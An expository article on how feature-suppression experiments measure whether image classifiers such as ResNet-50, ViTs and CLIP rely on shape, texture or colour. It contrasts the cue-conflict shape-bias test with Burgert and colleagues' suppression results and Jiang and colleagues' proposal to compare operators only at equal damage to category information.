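# Feature suppression in vision models and the need for comparable damage to category information

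## How suppression experiments work and why shape and texture became the test case

Feature suppression tests which visual information an image classifier uses. Researchers weaken one kind of information in a set of images, such as the fine surface patterns that make up texture, and measure how much the classifier's accuracy drops. They usually take a large drop to mean that the classifier depended on the weakened information. The method belongs to interpretability research, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Neuroscientists also follow the results because many use the same networks as models of human vision.

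Shape and texture have drawn more of this attention than other features. Two common ways of testing them have produced results that appear to conflict.

### The classifiers

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each category on a fixed list. The standard list comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The version in common use has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories, many of them breeds of dog. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights until the correct category tends to receive the highest probability. Nobody specifies which properties of the picture the network should use, so it can use any regularity that separates the categories, such as the outline of a teapot or the weave of a dishcloth.

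A convolutional neural network, or CNN, slides small grids of weights called kernels across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. Each kernel produces a map of where a certain pattern, such as a vertical edge, occurs. The next layer repeats the operation on these maps, so later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Most experiments on shape and texture use ResNet-50, a CNN with fifty layers.

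The Vision Transformer (ViT) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) divides each image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for its position. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16. The network then applies self-attention, which updates each patch's representation with a weighted mixture of all the others, however far apart they are. Each kernel in a CNN covers only a small neighbourhood, so its design favours local patterns, whereas a ViT has to learn nearly all spatial relations from its training data. When trained on ImageNet alone, the paper's ViTs were a few percentage points less accurate than CNNs of similar size, but they matched or surpassed CNNs when trained on 14 million to 300 million images.

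### One experiment from start to finish

The experiment begins with a trained network and a set of test photographs. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) assembled 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and airplane. They mostly chose those that a ResNet-50 classified with the highest confidence, while balancing subcategories such as different kinds of cat.

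The network's 1,000 probabilities first have to become 16. The researchers add up the probabilities of all ImageNet categories that fall under one everyday category, so that "tabby cat" and "Siamese cat" both count towards "cat". They record how often the network is right. Then they run every picture through an operator, the image transformation that does the suppressing, and feed the altered pictures to the same network. They do not retrain it. The comparison of the two scores gives the retained accuracy:

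$$\text{retained accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{sup}}}{A_{\text{orig}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{sup}}$ is accuracy on the suppressed pictures and $A_{\text{orig}}$ is accuracy on the originals. A network whose accuracy drops from 90% to 72% has a retained accuracy of 0.80.

This simple ratio has a flaw. A classifier that has lost all useful information still gets some answers right by luck, and how many depends on the number of categories. When Burgert and colleagues compared datasets of different sizes, from holiday-style photographs to medical scans and satellite images, they therefore rescaled the measure so that chance performance becomes 0 and original accuracy becomes 1:

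$$\text{rescaled retained accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{sup}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{orig}} - A_{\text{chance}}}, \qquad A_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1}{C}$$

$C$ is the number of categories. With 16 categories, chance is 6.25%, and the fall from 90% to 72% gives 0.79, close to the plain ratio of 0.80. With two categories, chance is 50%, and the same fall gives 0.55. A plain ratio of 0.80 can therefore mean that the network has lost almost half of its accuracy above chance.

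### What the operators do to a picture

Grayscale conversion removes hue but keeps brightness. This makes ripe and unripe tomatoes hard to tell apart, but a cat is still easy to recognize.

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights fall off with distance along a bell curve, whose width, σ, sets the strength of the blur. Textures such as fur, gravel and cloth smooth out first because they vary over short distances. Blur also softens outlines, which is a problem for experiments meant to remove texture and leave shape intact.

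Bilateral filtering preserves outlines better. It also averages over neighbouring pixels, but it gives little weight to those whose colour is very different, so the averaging largely stops at strong edges. The result has smooth surfaces inside crisp contours, somewhat like a printed poster.

Patch shuffle disrupts shape by cutting the picture into a grid of tiles and rearranging them at random. Burgert and colleagues used a three-by-three grid to disrupt global shape, the outline of the whole object, and a six-by-six grid to disrupt local shape, the form of its parts. On a picture 224 pixels wide, the smaller tiles are about 37 pixels across. The surface pattern inside each tile stays the same, but the shuffle also adds straight seams that were not in the photograph and mixes pieces of background with pieces of the object.

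Because of those side effects, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used grid distortion instead in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. Grid distortion lays a regular mesh over the image, shifts the mesh points and stretches the image smoothly between them. This bends contours and distorts proportions without creating seams.

The settings of these operators have no common unit. Blur has a width in pixels, patch shuffle has a number of tiles, grid distortion has a mesh density and a maximum displacement, and grayscale conversion has no adjustable setting. Nobody can tell from the settings alone whether a blur with σ = 2 is a stronger or weaker intervention than a six-by-six shuffle.

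### The cue-conflict experiment

The experiment that made shape and texture the standard test case used a different method. In the 2010s, researchers commonly thought that CNNs combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Some findings fit this account poorly. CNNs could still classify pictures whose overall layout was destroyed, and they did badly on sketches. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge had also built BagNets, modified networks that use only small windows of the picture and cannot relate distant parts to one another. With windows nine pixels across, a BagNet had the correct ImageNet category among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

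Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tried to settle the matter by comparing CNNs with people. They first removed information from the images. Removing color made little difference to either group, but CNNs did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was larger on edge drawings. The researchers recognized that CNNs might have done worse because they depend on texture or because they had trained on photographs. CNNs tend to perform badly after any large change in the statistics of their input, such as the change from photographs to silhouettes.

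They therefore looked for images with natural-looking surfaces in which shape and texture indicated different categories. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, covering the same 16 categories. For animals, the texture was a patch of skin or fur. For man-made things, it was many identical objects, such as rows of bottles. All four CNNs in the study classified all of these pictures correctly. The researchers then paired objects with textures and combined each pair by style transfer, a procedure that searches for an image whose layout matches one source and whose surface statistics match another. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. In 80 of these, shape and texture came from the same category, which left 1,200 images in which they conflicted.

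The best-known example is an image of a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 gave the plain photograph of the cat a 71.1% probability of being a tabby. Its top prediction for the version with elephant skin was "Indian elephant", at 63.9%.

Ten people took the same test. Each image stayed on the screen for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing in the brain, and the participant then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions favoured neither cue. The score, now known as shape bias, is

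$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

where $n_{\text{shape}}$ counts the answers that match the shape category and $n_{\text{texture}}$ those that match the texture category. People scored 95.9%. AlexNet, the oldest of the CNNs, scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. When Geirhos and colleagues told another ten participants to ignore the shape and click on the texture, even they kept a substantial shape bias.

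The shape bias formula leaves out every image for which the model's answer matches neither the shape nor the texture. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested a ResNet-50 that gave the shape category for 11.7% of the images and the texture category for 48.4%. Its shape bias of 19.5% is therefore calculated from about 60% of the images.

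The texture preference of CNNs also depends on how they are trained. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer gave away the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. Hermann and colleagues reached 62.2% without using paintings. They distorted colours, added blur and noise, cropped the training pictures less severely and trained for longer, but ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, reported a shape bias of 20% to 40% for typical networks. They raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 34% to 90% by starting its training on blurry pictures with weak contrast and colour, then sharpening them on a schedule modelled on human development from birth to the age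 of 25.

Researchers still use the test. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) applies a version of it to networks trained with the help of text, and reports a marked shift from texture towards shape. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call it the most widely adopted framework for studying such biases, but found that even people struggle to recognise many of its images.

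### Preference and reliance

A shape bias of 22% describes a model's choices when shape and texture conflict. Jiang and colleagues call this cue preference. They distinguish it from feature reliance, which is how much a model depends on a feature to recognize ordinary pictures correctly. In ordinary pictures the cues agree, so a cat has both the outline and the fur of a cat.

A network might label the cat with elephant skin "elephant" and treat most images of this kind the same way, which means its cue preference is for texture. Suppose it also labels 90 of 100 ordinary cat photographs correctly. If it still gets 86 right after the fur is blurred away, it relied very little on fur, because what remained of the cat was enough. If it gets only 30 right, it relied on fur heavily. The cue-conflict test cannot distinguish these outcomes, because the network's cue preference is the same in both.

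There is evidence that preference and reliance differ. Hermann and colleagues extracted more information about shape from the later layers of a CNN than its answers reflected, so a network may carry shape information that doesn't determine its answer when cues conflict. Burgert and colleagues suggest that a network can favor a cue merely because it is more conspicuous in the test image, even if it is no better a guide to the category. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) stress that people and networks can use both cues at once. They point out that shape bias is a relative score, which rises when a network gets better at shape but also when it merely gets worse at texture.

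Suppression seems to be the more direct test of reliance, since it works on ordinary photographs and doesn't require images with conflicting features. Using it, Burgert and colleagues found that ImageNet-trained CNNs depend most on local shape, which seems to contradict the earlier result. Yet the size of a drop in accuracy also depends on the operator used to suppress the feature. An operator that turned every image a uniform grey would reduce any classifier to guessing without revealing which feature it had used. Blur and patch shuffle are far milder, but each still destroys some of the information that distinguishes a cat from a dog, and there is no reason to expect them to destroy equal amounts. Jiang and colleagues, who devised a Semantic Degradation Index to estimate this category-level damage, note that a larger drop can mean stronger reliance, greater damage or both. Comparing the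 drops from two operators therefore doesn't by itself show which feature a model relies on more.

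## The case for reading reliance directly from accuracy drops

Burgert and colleagues argue that an accuracy drop is a better guide to reliance than any result from the cue-conflict test. If a network still names the object after an operator has weakened its texture, then it didn't need much of that texture, whichever cue it would have followed in a cue-conflict image. They presented this argument at NeurIPS in December 2025, along with a critique of the cue-conflict images and an experiment on people and networks.

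The motive was partly practical: the researchers wanted to compare networks trained on everyday photographs with networks trained on satellite images, according to BIFOLD's *New Study Challenges Long-Held Assumption About How AI “Sees” Images*, an announcement from the Berlin institute behind the study. The cue-conflict test could not make that comparison because it needs objects with recognizable outlines, which a satellite picture of farmland lacks. It also cannot measure reliance on colour, since it counts only shape and texture answers. Blurring, shuffling and grayscale conversion can be applied to any image.

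### Objections to the cue-conflict test

Burgert and colleagues point out that style transfer carried over colour and fragments of outline from the second picture, when it was supposed to take only the texture. One of their examples combines the shape of a boat with the "texture" of chairs, which, like the rows of bottles, was a picture of many identical objects. Such a picture fits Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, even though every object in it has a shape. A network that answers "chair" to the boat picture may have recognized part of a chair, but that answer still counts as a texture answer.

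Style transfer also spreads the texture over the whole picture. When Geirhos and colleagues gave an airplane the texture of clocks, the clock pattern filled the sky as well, leaving one airplane outline and clock fragments everywhere. CNNs pool local evidence from all positions, so the texture category gets more weight simply because it covers more of the image.

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) had already found evidence for this in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*. They faded the background of the cue-conflict images to white in steps and tested networks roughly as psychologists test young children. Each trial had an anchor image, a second image that shared its shape and a third that shared its texture, and they checked which of the two was closer to the anchor in the network's internal features. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 matched by shape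 in 2% of trials with the original background and in slightly more than half with a white one. The ViTs reached 70% to 80% with a white background. A ResNet-50 with random weights also favoured shape, which suggests that overlapping pixels explain some of the effect. But when Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions to remove the overlap, every network still chose shape more often than chance.

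Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks on similar masked images and found that shape-bias scores rose consistently. Masking raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylized images would have. Geirhos and colleagues had found a hint of this effect in a control experiment that filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white. The CNNs' texture bias was less pronounced on these images, though the researchers found them harder to interpret. *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) argues that texture bias is built into the design of CNNs, but agrees that background texture confounds the test.

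This objection is well supported, but it doesn't remove the difference between networks and people. With no background texture, the standard ResNet-50 barely preferred shape, whereas people had overwhelmingly chosen shape even with the background texture in place.

Burgert and colleagues suspect that the human score is also inflated, because participants answered by clicking on category icons that were silhouettes. Someone who was unsure what they had seen might have looked for the icon with the matching outline. Geirhos and colleagues did find that people kept choosing shape when told to choose texture, but those participants used the same icons. Burgert and colleagues used written category names in their own experiment but did not repeat the cue-conflict test with them, so nobody knows how much the icons mattered, though they can't explain the networks' preference for texture.

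### Checking the operators

A suppression experiment needs operators that weaken one feature and leave the others intact. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail, and shape as the information in the contours and spatial arrangement of the whole object and its parts. They chose two operators for each feature and checked the shape and texture operators on 800 ImageNet photographs with four measurements. Each measurement compares the altered picture $\hat{x}$ with the original $x$, both in grayscale.

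Two of the measurements concern texture. For local variance (LV), the researchers divide the picture into windows 11 pixels across, calculate how much the brightness varies within each window, and average the results. Fur has a high local variance and a clear sky has a low one. Writing the average as $V$,

$$\text{LV} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{V(\hat{x})}{V(x)}\right)$$

High-frequency energy (HFE) uses the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. Long waves capture gradual changes in brightness and short waves capture fine detail and sharp edges. The researchers calculate the share of the picture's total energy that lies in the shorter waves:

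$$h(x) = \frac{\sum_{(u,v)\in\mathcal{H}} |\mathcal{F}(x)_{u,v}|^2}{\sum_{(u,v)} |\mathcal{F}(x)_{u,v}|^2}, \qquad \text{HFE} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{h(\hat{x})}{h(x)}\right)$$

$\mathcal{F}(x)$ is the Fourier transform of the picture, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of frequencies above a cutoff.

The other two measurements concern shape. Edge similarity starts from a map of how steeply the brightness changes at each pixel, which is high along contours. The researchers make such a map for both pictures and compare the two with the structural similarity index, a standard measure of how alike two images look from region to region. Gradient correlation (GC) also uses changes in brightness, but keeps their direction. It is the correlation between the two pictures' horizontal changes, averaged with the correlation between their vertical changes:

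$$\text{GC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{corr}(\partial_x x,\ \partial_x \hat{x}) + \text{corr}(\partial_y x,\ \partial_y \hat{x})\right]$$

An unaltered picture scores 1 on all four.

| Operator | Local variance | High-frequency energy | Edge similarity | Gradient correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter, 11-pixel window | 0.548 | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.855 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 2 | 0.392 | 0.306 | 0.744 | 0.579 |
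| Patch shuffle, 6 × 6 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.205 | 0.147 |

By these measurements, the bilateral filter removes about half of the texture and keeps most of the edges. Gaussian blur removes more texture but damages the gradients more. Burgert and colleagues also tried two simpler smoothing methods, box blur and median filtering, which damaged edges much more. Non-local means, a denoising method, kept the edges but left about 70% of the texture. Their main experiment therefore used the bilateral filter. Jiang and colleagues later applied the same Gaussian blur to their own set of photographs and obtained almost the same four values, including 0.389 for local variance and 0.303 for high-frequency energy.

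Patch shuffle's perfect texture scores of 1.000 mean that shuffling removed no fine detail on this measure, but they don't reflect how much the seams between tiles added. Shuffling only moves pixels, so the picture's total energy stays the same. However, the seams are sharp edges that shift some of that energy into the high frequencies. The ratio in the HFE formula can then rise above 1, and the formula caps it at 1.

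### People and networks on the same photographs

The 800 photographs in the main experiment came from ImageNet's validation set, which is separate from its training pictures. Too few pictures of airplanes, knives and ovens passed the confidence-based selection, so the researchers added some by hand.

Each photograph had five versions: the original, the three-by-three shuffle for global shape, the six-by-six shuffle for local shape, a bilateral-filtered version and a grayscale version. The bilateral filter had a window of 12 pixels, a colour setting of 170 and a spatial setting of 75. The colour setting determines how different two pixels can be and still blend, and the spatial setting determines how quickly a pixel's influence fades with distance.

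Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of any photograph, so nobody could recognize a shuffled cat by remembering the intact one. As in the cue-conflict test, each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise. The participant then chose from 16 category names in alphabetical order or clicked "not clear". After every hundred trials, participants took an attention test that required them to click on a category they knew to be wrong, and the researchers discarded results from people who failed.

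The networks classified the same pictures. Burgert and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5. The table shows retained accuracy for people and five of the twelve networks. The last column gives accuracy on the original pictures. CLIP is a ViT trained to match 400 million pictures with their captions. ConvNeXtV2 and EfficientNet are CNNs newer than ResNet-50.

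| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed | Accuracy on originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 | 0.954 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 | 0.931 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.949 | 0.647 | 0.925 | 0.969 | 0.940 |
| EfficientNet | 0.870 | 0.240 | 0.892 | 0.987 | 0.856 |
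| CLIP | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 | 0.936 |

The most important row in the table is the ResNet-50 with standard training, because it is closest to the networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested. This network lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the filter smoothed away texture and nearly three quarters after the six-by-six shuffle. These results are hard to reconcile with a network that recognizes objects mainly by texture, which should have done fairly well on the shuffled images because the shuffle leaves the texture inside each tile intact.

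The result concerns local shape, however. The three-by-three shuffle, which breaks up the outline of the whole object, did slightly less harm than the texture filter. Its tiles are about 75 pixels wide, twice as wide as those in the six-by-six shuffle. The network therefore seems to need structure that fits inside the larger tiles but not the smaller ones, perhaps a wheel or a cat's face. Burgert and colleagues use this to reinterpret the cue-conflict result. The supposed textures contained local shapes, so networks that seemed to follow texture may have been following local shape.

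People were also most affected by the six-by-six shuffle, but they kept 76% of their accuracy. The gap between people and the standard ResNet-50 was 0.487 (95% confidence interval ±0.017) in this condition, compared with 0.184 under texture suppression. The human results might also roughly indicate how much each operator damages a picture, but Burgert and colleagues do not use them that way.

The two ResNet-50s have the same design, so the difference between them comes from training. The standard version was trained on 100 passes through ImageNet, with random cropping and mirroring. The modern version had 600 passes and much heavier alterations, such as blending two pictures, pasting part of one into another and erasing random rectangles. The modern training raised retained accuracy under local shape suppression from 0.276 to 0.618, close to the 0.636 of a ViT. Burgert and colleagues conclude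 that heavy reliance on local shape is not inherent to CNNs. But EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, a small CNN for phones, retained only 0.240 and 0.217 despite modern training, and they accept that design or limited capacity may also play a part.

CLIP came closest to people overall, and Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from captions made it more humanlike. But CLIP also trained on far more images, and the comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of language. DeiT, a transformer trained only on ImageNet, also kept 0.730 of its accuracy under local shape suppression, not far below CLIP's 0.758.

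The 0.5 threshold makes the networks look somewhat more fragile than they are, since a network can rank the right category first and still miss the threshold. When Burgert and colleagues took the highest-ranked category instead, the standard ResNet-50 kept 0.361 under local shape suppression and 0.840 under texture suppression. ConvNeXtV2 rose from 0.647 to 0.748 under local shape suppression, almost level with people. The order of the conditions stayed the same for all three networks they checked this way.

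### Other evidence for the result

One operator per feature is weak support for a general claim, so Burgert and colleagues repeated the work with a second set. They rotated the tiles in place instead of shuffling them, used Gaussian blur instead of the bilateral filter, and mixed up the colour channels instead of removing colour. The results were similar on five collections of ordinary photographs, including ImageNet, flowers and pets. Disrupting shape did the most harm, especially with small tiles. Networks trained only on one of the smaller collections relied more on texture and colour than networks first trained on ImageNet. With the same method, the ranking of features was different for medical and satellite images.

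The pattern also held across most of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. On average, retained accuracy was 0.24 under local shape suppression and 0.62 under texture suppression. Suppressing local shape reduced accuracy more than suppressing texture in 88.0% of the categories, and more than suppressing colour in 94.2%. The exceptions make sense. Accuracy on zebra, corn, spider's web and stone wall stayed unusually high when the researchers shuffled the tiles, as one would expect of things with a distinctive repeating pattern. Accuracy on bath towels and stingrays fell unusually far when texture was suppressed. Random damage to the pictures would give no reason to expect these particular exceptions.

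Removing one feature at a time can hide reliance, because a network that loses texture may fall back on colour. Burgert and colleagues therefore suppressed two features at once and measured accuracy with only the third left. Accuracy was highest with shape, lower with texture, and close to zero with colour. This is useful support because it measures what each feature can do nearly alone, whereas the main experiment measures how well the network does without it. But the test uses the same operators as the main experiment. At its setting in the validation table, the bilateral filter leaves about half of the high-frequency energy, so pictures with "only shape" may still contain a good deal of texture.

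The researchers also tested whether the seams from patch shuffle, rather than the loss of shape, caused the drop in accuracy. They copied just the seams onto unshuffled photographs. With an eight-by-eight grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.540 on these pictures and 0.069 on fully shuffled ones. The seams lower accuracy, but they don't account for most of the loss. This test may even overstate their effect, since the copied lines also interrupt some of the object's contours.

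### Limitations that Burgert and colleagues concede

Burgert and colleagues define shape, texture and colour by what their operators do, and acknowledge that the features overlap in real pictures. No operator completely removes one feature without affecting the others. A filtered photograph still has some visible texture, and a shuffled one still has some shape. Kayyam's main objection to suppression experiments is that a network may answer correctly by using what is left of the suppressed feature. A small drop in accuracy after texture suppression could then mean that the filter was too weak.

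They also concede that the operators add artefacts, such as blocky patterns and unnatural smoothness, which may affect a network for reasons unrelated to the suppressed feature. Some networks may have been trained on images with similar artefacts. For example, erasing rectangles during training resembles patch shuffle in some ways. Part of the modern ResNet-50's advantage under local shape suppression could therefore come from training on broken-up images rather than from using a broader range of features.

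The human results apply more narrowly, because people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories. These conditions made the comparison with networks fair, but they are unlike ordinary seeing.

Burgert and colleagues chose each operator's setting to weaken its target while sparing the other features. They did not check whether the filter and the shuffle destroy similar amounts of category information, which is the objection Jiang and colleagues raise.

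## The case for comparing only ablations that do equal damage to category information

In July 2026, Jiang and colleagues agreed with Burgert and colleagues that suppression is a good way to study reliance, but objected to that team's method of comparing results. A drop in accuracy reflects damage to category information as well as reliance, so Jiang and colleagues proposed comparing two ablations (experiments that remove part of a system or of its input) only at settings where they do about the same damage to that information.

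### One drop with two causes

The problem appears even with a single operator at several strengths. In a test of the seams between tiles, Burgert and colleagues ran the standard ResNet-50 on pictures cut into smaller and smaller shuffled tiles. It scored 0.921 with a two-by-two shuffle, 0.548 with a four-by-four and 0.069 with an eight-by-eight. The network's weights, and therefore its reliance on shape in ordinary photographs, stayed the same while the damage from shuffling grew.

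The choice of grid can even reverse the ranking of features. In the main experiment, the three-by-three shuffle would make shape slightly less important to this network than texture, while the six-by-six shuffle makes it far more important. Burgert and colleagues attribute the difference to local shape, which only the finer grid disrupts. They may be right, but a finer grid also destroys more category information. The accuracies alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

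Testing many strengths doesn't solve the problem either, because the operators' strengths have no common unit. Burgert and colleagues plotted accuracy against the strength of each operator, but the horizontal axis is the number of tiles for shape and the filter settings for texture. Grid distortion and Gaussian blur, which Jiang and colleagues chose, also have no unit in common.

Unequal damage is a problem when researchers compare the accuracy drops caused by two operators, such as a shuffle and a filter. It can also be a problem when they apply one operator to two datasets, because a filter that barely affects the difference between a cat and a car may erase the difference between two kinds of farmland. When two networks classify the same altered pictures, the damage is the same for both. The finding that modern training makes a ResNet-50 more robust to shuffling therefore doesn't depend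 on how harsh the shuffle is compared with the filter.

Vision scientists address a similar problem with ideal observer analysis, which calculates the best performance possible with the information available. According to *An image reconstruction framework for characterizing initial visual encoding*, this separates the effects of the visual representation from inefficiencies in the decision that follows. If even an ideal observer confuses two blurred pictures, a person who confuses them hasn't necessarily used the information badly. *Facial feature representations in visual working memory* applies a similar comparison to faces, where some features carry more information about identity than others.

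Psychologists face a related difficulty when they compare impairments on two tasks. *The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition* examined whether anxiety affects verbal and spatial memory differently. A larger effect on one task could simply mean that the task was more sensitive, so the researchers first calculated each task's discriminating power, which is the variance of its scores multiplied by their reliability. It was 33.36 for the verbal task and 49.25 for the spatial one. The difference was not statistically significant, and they treated the tasks as equally sensitive. A nonsignificant difference in a small sample is rather weak evidence of equality, but the check has the same purpose as the one Jiang and colleagues want for image operators.

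### What the low-level scores leave out

Burgert and colleagues checked their operators with four scores. These favour an operator that suppresses its target feature and preserves the others, but they don't determine how strongly it should suppress the target.

The researchers also averaged the two scores for each feature. On average, the bilateral filter left 0.521 of the texture, and the six-by-six shuffle left 0.176 of the shape. These averages are on different scales, as are the settings, so the lower number doesn't show that the shuffle is harsher. The texture average reflects variation in brightness and the amount of fine detail, while the shape average reflects how well the edges of two pictures line up.

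Jiang and colleagues show that the shape scores can be misleading. When they move a picture five pixels to the side, about 2% of its width, both shape scores fall substantially, even though the object is still perfectly recognizable and the texture scores hardly change.

The shape scores fall because they compare the two pictures position by position. In a row of ten pixels with one sharp edge, the change in brightness might be 1 at the third pixel and 0 everywhere else. Shifting the row by five pixels moves the 1 to the eighth pixel. Although the original and shifted rows contain the same edge, their correlation is −0.11, compared with 1 for identical rows. Edges in photographs are wider and often overlap after the shift, so the real scores don't fall this far. The texture scores change little because they add up variation over the whole picture, mostly regardless of where it occurs.

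The five-pixel shift didn't remove any shape, but it would count as severe shape suppression if the shape scores were taken as a measure of damage. If a network then classified the shifted pictures as well as the originals, someone relying on those scores would naturally but wrongly conclude that the network doesn't need shape.

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) shifted pictures by a single pixel to imitate a slight change in the camera's direction. This could significantly change the internal representation of about 40% of the test images in leading networks of the time. The translation example still holds because it concerns the information left in the picture. But the result shows that a network's errors are a poor measure of damage, since a network can fail on a picture that has lost almost no information.

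Jiang and colleagues' measurements of their own operators support the same conclusion. They used a Gaussian blur with σ = 2 and a grid distortion with eight grid steps and a displacement limit of 0.8. A score of 1 again means no change.

| Score | Grid distortion | Gaussian blur | Grayscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local variance | 0.811 | 0.389 | 0.995 |
| High-frequency energy | 0.817 | 0.303 | 0.994 |
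| Edge similarity | 0.223 | 0.787 | 0.996 |
| Gradient correlation | 0.015 | 0.567 | 0.995 |

Grid distortion reduced gradient correlation almost to zero, yet a ResNet-50 kept 72% of its accuracy on the distorted pictures. They must still have contained plenty of category information, so gradient correlation doesn't measure it. Grayscale conversion left all four scores close to 1, but the same network lost about 12% of its accuracy. The scores measure patterns of brightness, so they can't reflect the loss of colour.

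Jiang and colleagues therefore use the low-level scores only to check that blur mainly affects texture and distortion mainly affects shape, and they measure the size of the damage separately.

### A toy example

Simple arithmetic shows how unequal damage can reverse a ranking. Suppose that the drop in accuracy, $D$, equals the network's reliance on a cue, $r$, multiplied by the share of that cue's category information that the operator removes, $f$:

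$$D = r \times f$$

Suppose a network's reliance is 0.6 on texture and 0.4 on shape. A researcher suppresses texture with a blur and shape with a shuffle.

| Cue and operator | Reliance | Share removed, unequal damage | Drop | Share removed, equal damage | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture, blur | 0.6 | 30% | 0.18 | 50% | 0.30 |
| Shape, shuffle | 0.4 | 80% | 0.32 | 50% | 0.20 |

With the unequal settings, the shuffle causes the larger drop, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the network relies more on shape. When each operator removes half of its cue's information, the larger drop comes from suppressing the cue that the network relies on more.

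Unequal damage doesn't always reverse the order. In this example, the researcher gets the order wrong only if the share the shuffle removes is more than 1.5 times the share the blur removes, because 0.6 divided by 0.4 is 1.5. Here the shares are 80% and 30%, a ratio of about 2.7, so the order is reversed.

The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how unequal the damage would have to be to overturn the result for the standard ResNet-50. That network lost 0.724 of its accuracy under the six-by-six shuffle and 0.205 under the texture filter, a ratio of 3.5. If the toy formula held, texture could be the more important cue only if the share of shape information removed by the shuffle was more than 3.5 times the share of texture information removed by the filter. The averaged low-level scores suggest that the shuffle removed 82% of the shape information and the filter removed 48% of the texture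 information. That ratio is only 1.7, so shape would still be the more important cue.

However, the translation example shows that the shape scores can be far from the true damage, so the ratio of 1.7 isn't reliable. Unequal damage could make the ranking wrong, but finding out whether it does requires measuring how much category information each operator destroys.

The toy example assumes that accuracy falls in proportion to the damage, whereas a real network may tolerate mild damage and then fail quickly. In the seam test, the ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy going from a two-by-two to a four-by-four shuffle than it had from the first cut. The example also assumes that each operator affects only one cue, but real blur softens outlines too. If the blur that removes 50% of the texture information also removed 20% of the shape information, accuracy would fall by 0.38 instead of 0.30.

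The example also assumes that the cues can't replace each other. A network that can recognize a zebra from either its stripes or its outline may lose no accuracy when one of them is removed, even though it normally uses both. The example ignores artefacts such as seams, too. It also equalizes the share of each cue that the operators remove, whereas Jiang and colleagues equalize the total damage to category information. These quantities differ if one cue carries more of that information than the other.

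### Building the Semantic Degradation Index

A useful measure of damage must apply to every operator, respond to differences between categories, and be independent of the network under test. If researchers adjusted blur and distortion until a ResNet-50 lost the same accuracy under both, the two drops would be equal by construction and could not show which feature the network relies on more.

Jiang and colleagues therefore built the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) from handcrafted features, which are computed with fixed formulas rather than by a trained neural network. They calculated it on 800 photographs, selected by the same procedure that Burgert and colleagues used. They described each photograph with a long list of numbers, found the combinations of those numbers that best separated the categories in the clean photographs, and measured how much of that separation remained after suppression.

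The first step reduces each picture to 128 by 128 pixels and divides it with a spatial pyramid, a set of increasingly fine grids. The pyramid's 21 regions are the whole picture, its four quarters and its sixteen sixteenths. This preserves information about location, so a pattern at the top of the picture counts separately from the same pattern at the bottom.

The next step is a wavelet-packet decomposition, which sorts the variation inside each region by fineness and direction. A pair of filters separates gradual from rapid changes, first along one axis and then along the other. This produces four smaller images called subbands, one a smoothed version of the region and three containing detail in different directions. The decomposition then splits all four subbands again, whereas an ordinary wavelet transform would split only the smoothed one. Three rounds produce $4^3 = 64$ subbands. Jiang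 and colleagues do this separately for red, green and blue, using a standard short filter called db2.

The method takes the absolute value of every number in every subband and replaces each value $x$ with $\log(1+x)$ so that a few very strong edges don't dominate. It computes the pyramid separately for each of the three colour channels, which yields at least 147,000 numbers per picture. Blur mostly shrinks the numbers for fine detail, while distortion changes the location and orientation of that detail. Because both operators change the same list of numbers, their effects can be measured on a common scale.

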